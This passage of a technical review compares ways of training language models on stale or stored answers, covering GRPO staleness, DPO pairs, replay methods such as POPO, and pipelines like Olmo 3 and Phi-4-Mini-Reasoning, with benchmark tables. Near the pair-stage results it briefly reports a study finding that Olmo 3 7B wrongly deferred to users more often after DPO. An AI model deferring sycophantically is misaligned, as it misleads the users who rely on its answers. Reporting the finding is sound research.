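| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% | 22.7 and 18.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% | 20.5 and 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% | 23.7 and 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% | 58.2 and 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% | 61.9 and 51.3 |

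Ordinary GRPO scored 4 to 9 points lower when trained on stale answers. As the model diverged from the version that wrote the answers, more tokens fell outside the clipping range and stopped contributing to training. When Tian and colleagues widened the range to between 0 and 5, the model learned quickly at first but later collapsed.

They traced the collapse to wrong answers. Repeated updates can reduce the probability of one token in a wrong answer to less than a ten-thousandth of its original value. The current model would then almost never write the text that follows, but the later tokens can still have ordinary ratios, so GRPO keeps pushing them down. Removing these later tokens prevented the collapse, but removing only the very unlikely tokens did not. μ-GRPO uses the wide clipping range and drops a whole wrong answer as soon as one of its tokens passes the threshold. This problem hardly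 arises with fresh sampling, because a model soon stops producing answers that training has made unlikely.

The group's baseline becomes outdated too. Suppose three of the eight answers in a group were correct when the model wrote them, but the model now solves the problem seven times out of eight. The stored advantages are still +0.625 and −0.375, although the current pass rate would give +0.125 and −0.875. An outdated baseline only adds noise if the importance weights are exact, but with GRPO's clipped token ratios it can also bias the update.

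Answers can also become stale while they wait for the rest of their group. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO can't use any answer until the whole group is complete, and training may continue in the meantime.

The number of updates is an unreliable measure of staleness. In *GAC* (2026), ordinary GRPO lost accuracy when answers were 16 updates old and collapsed at 32, an age that did no harm in Hou's runs. *GAC* proposes a method that controls how gradients align, which reached 53.7% with answers 16 updates old, compared with 53.8% for fresh answers. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses no importance weights in its method, and accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% as the interval between refreshes grew from 8 to 128 updates. How much one update changes a model depends on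 the learning rate and the batch size, so the change in the answers' probabilities is probably a better measure of staleness than their age.

Tian and colleagues also tested how much a model can learn from a fixed set of answers. They generated eight answers to every training problem once and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on these. The model scored 44.2% when the set was divided into 1,259 small updates and 41.9% when it was divided into 157 large ones. In another test, they kept the number of updates at 4,096 and varied how often the model wrote new answers. One round of generation gave 45.7%, two rounds 46.1%, four 48.0% and eight 47.3%, so a few rounds were enough in this setting. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint on the test benchmarks, so they would not show a decline later in training.

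### Why DPO accepts answers from any source

The DPO loss uses only the probability of each answer under the current model and under the reference model, with no ratio between the current model and the one that wrote the answers. These probabilities can be computed for any text, so a person, an earlier checkpoint or a different model could have written either answer.

In theory, training reaches the same solution wherever the pairs came from, provided the data is unlimited, the pairs cover every possible answer, the Bradley–Terry model is right, and the network can represent any set of scores. A real network can't represent every set of scores. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with unlimited data and pairs that cover all the answers, in which DPO moves the model in the right direction, in the wrong direction or not at all, depending on how often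 each pair occurs.

The loss is another reason stale pairs teach less. A repeated pair adds little once the model clearly prefers the right answer. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, it can also fall while both answers become less likely and answers that nobody has judged become more likely. Fresh pairs would soon include those answers, but a fixed set never does. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that if batches of fresh pairs are large enough, each update brings the model closer to the target, so its next answers cover the important possibilities better and the next update has a smaller error.

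Using moderately stale answer pairs seems to do DPO little harm, since only fully offline pairs did clearly worse than fresh ones in the Meta study's mathematics runs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the developer generates one batch of pairs from the current model before training and mixes it with stored pairs from other sources.

Pairs from another model may teach a model to avoid mistakes it would never make. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) turns answers from a large model's reinforcement learning into pairs for a smaller one. It also warns that DPO may fail if the smaller model gives the preferred answers very low probability, and proposes first training the smaller model to imitate such answers.

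### Returning old groups to the batch

Replay methods store answers and mix them into later batches. In *RLVR without Ineffective Samples*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) present Group Prioritized Off-Policy Optimization (POPO), which generates a normal batch, removes the uniform groups, and replaces them with the most recent mixed groups from earlier batches. If 40% of new groups are mixed, each mixed group is used in 2.5 updates on average. DAPO's resampling would instead generate about 2.5 times as many answers.

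POPO replays whole groups because adding single old answers to a new group mixes answers from two models. The group's mean reward then no longer estimates either model's pass rate.

To correct for the answers' age, POPO splits the importance ratio of each token into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{\pi_{\text{then}}}=\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}}{\pi_{\text{then}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{\pi_{\text{start}}}$$

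Here $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model at the start of the current training step. POPO clips only the factor on the right. Suppose a token in a correct answer had a probability of 20% when the model wrote it, 30% at the start of the step and 33% now. Ordinary clipping would use the full ratio of 33% to 20%, which is 1.65 and outside the range, so the token would contribute nothing. POPO clips the ratio of 33% to 30%, which is 1.1 and within the range, and multiplies the token's contribution by 1.5 to correct for the answer's age.

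| Task and model size | GRPO | DAPO | POPO | Hours, DAPO and POPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 3B | 51.6% | 61.5% | 60.4% | 5.6 and 3.2 |
| Geometry with images, 3B | 44.9% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 11.2 and 6.8 |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 53.8% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 30 and 16 |
| Mathematics, 7B | 61.7% | 63.2% | 63.3% | 55 and 34 |

POPO scored within about a point of DAPO on every task while using far fewer generations. On Countdown, POPO and GRPO each used 205,000 generations, while DAPO used 877,000. On geometry, POPO used 492,000 and DAPO used 1,438,000. POPO beat GRPO by a large margin on these two tasks but by only about 1.5 points in mathematics.

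In further tests on Countdown, removing uniform groups without replacing them was only slightly better than GRPO, so most of the gain came from the replayed groups. Drawing mixed groups at random from a store ten times the size of a batch made training collapse, as did treating replayed answers as fresh. Clipping the full ratio slowed learning. Choosing the groups whose probabilities had changed least worked about as well as choosing the newest, but took 4.8 hours instead of 3.2.

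Other replay methods did less well in the same comparison. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes two of them: ARPO, which combines fresh and stored answers so that fewer groups are uniform, and RePO, which selects stored answers by age and reward. With the 1.5B model, they scored 53.3% and 54.6% respectively in mathematics, compared with 53.8% for GRPO. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) also found no consistent benefit from simple replay across three model sizes, and at 4 billion parameters it was worse than GRPO. The paper's proposed method, which chooses stored answers by their advantage and limits their age, outperformed GRPO after the same number of training tokens, with only 86% as many prompts.

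*Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) checks the change in the model directly. It combines 128 stored groups with 256 fresh ones and excludes any stored group whose probabilities have drifted too far.

Old answers can also help without entering the gradient. In *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026), each group of eight contained one, two or four fresh answers, and the rest were stored answers to the same question. The stored answers were used only to help compute the advantages of the fresh ones. This avoids importance weights, since a baseline need not come from the current model. The paper reports results comparable to the best ordinary settings on GSM8K and MATH, with at most half as many fresh answers per update.

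### From stored pairs to verifier rewards

Developers can also train a model on stored pairs before reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, trained a model first by imitation, then with DPO and finally with verifier rewards. A judge model built the DPO pairs from the answers of many models. At that time developers used the DPO stage mainly to match people's preferences, but later recipes also use it to improve reasoning.

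Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) applied this order to a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters in *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*. They first trained it to imitate correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, with about eight answers per question. They then used the wrong answers, which are useless for imitation, as the rejected answers in DPO pairs. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on the model's own answers.

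Olmo 3 follows the same order of stages as Tülu 3 but takes its pairs from two models. For 200,000 prompts, Qwen3-32B generated the preferred answers and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B generated the rejected ones. The developers also built an "Instruct" version without long reasoning, for which a judge model chose some additional pairs. The final stage used verifiers for mathematics, code and instructions, and a judge model for conversation.

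A newer open recipe, AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), reuses the Olmo 3 pairs for a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active for each token. In the table, IFEval measures how precisely a model follows instructions.

| Model | Benchmark | After imitation | After pairs | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | AIME 2024 | 43.3% | 50.0% | 57.5% |
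| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | MATH-500 | 89.3% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | AIME 2025 | 57.6% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | IFEval | 77.9% | 75.9% | 88.2% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | AIME 2025 | 66.2% | 70.7% | 72.5% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | AIME 2025 | 7.2% | 20.4% | 32.5% |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | AIME 2025 | 8.2% | 23.3% | 57.9% |
| Instella-MoE | AIME 2025 | 71.4% | 73.2% | 73.4% |
| Instella-MoE | IFEval | 81.5% | 77.1% | 83.7% |

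The pair stage raised mathematics scores in all these models, by 2 to 15 points on AIME. Instruction following got worse in the reasoning models but recovered during reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B also wrongly deferred to the user more than twice as often after DPO, and that the rate stayed high after reinforcement learning.

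The contrast between preferred and weaker answers was essential to Olmo 3's gains. A development version of the 7B model averaged 70.3% on ten benchmarks. Training it to imitate the preferred answers lowered this average to 64.5%, while DPO on the same answers paired with the weaker ones raised it to 72.9%.

We can learn little from Instella-MoE about moving from pairs to verifier rewards in mathematics, because its verifiers checked only whether answers followed instructions. Training with those verifiers lowered the model's AIME 2025 score from 73.2% to 65.2%. The developers then used another training stage to combine the new instruction-following skill with the DPO model's mathematical ability.

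### Does the pair stage help the verifier stage?

Olmo 3 tested this by starting 1,000-step reinforcement learning runs from the 7B reasoning model with and without the pair stage.

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 70.1% | 57.6% | 67.8% |
| Imitation and pairs | 72.7% | 62.7% | 75.1% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 71.9% | 62.4% | 70.7% |
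| All three | 74.1% | 64.2% | 73.4% |

The model with the pair stage finished 2.2 points ahead, but each result comes from a single run, and a third of the lead comes from the science benchmark GPQA, one of the noisiest in the set. Reinforcement learning raised the average score by 1.8 points without the pair stage and by 1.4 points with it, although *Olmo 3* states that it brings greater improvements after DPO. The pairs gave the model a better starting point but did not make the later training more productive.

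The effect on the groups probably depends on how good the model already is. If every problem had the same pass rate, the Instruct 7B model's rise from 7.2% to 20.4% on AIME 2025 would increase the share of mixed groups of eight from 45% to 84%. The real increase would be smaller because problems differ in difficulty, but it should still be clear. For the 7B reasoning model, the same calculation gives about 98% both before and after the pair stage.

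For that model, the pairs may even have made some groups less informative. Before reinforcement learning, the developers removed every prompt that the starting model solved more than 62.5% of the time, and the DPO model solved additional prompts. The model that skipped the pair stage got similar results when trained on either filtered set, so it seems to have had little to learn from those additional prompts. But DPO raised the chance of at least one success in up to 32 attempts at AIME problems, which suggests that some very hard prompts became solvable. The model can learn something new from groups generated for such prompts.

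No report gives the share of mixed groups before and after the pair stage. In Olmo 3, the training program kept sampling until each batch contained only mixed groups, so a higher share would have reduced the number of answers it had to generate without changing the number of useful groups in each update.

Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning provides even less evidence on this question, because Xu and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning without the DPO stage. They plot a higher chance of success over many attempts after DPO, but they compare against the original model, so the gain also includes the effect of both imitation stages.

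### Several changes at once

These pipelines can't show whether a model learns more per answer from pairs or from groups. Between the last two stages of Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, the developers changed the loss from DPO to a form of GRPO, replaced DeepSeek-R1's answers with the model's own, and selected new prompts. In Olmo 3, the pairs also included text from a stronger model, which grading the model's own answers couldn't provide. A direct comparison would train two copies of the same checkpoint on the same stored answers, one with each loss, then repeat the test with fresh answers.

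The Olmo 3 test that left out the pair stage also did not replace it with anything else, and more reinforcement learning might have closed the gap. When the developers extended reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps for the 32B reasoning model, its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5% to 78.1%. This 5.6-point gain exceeds the 4.5 points from the pair stage, though the extra steps required far more generation.
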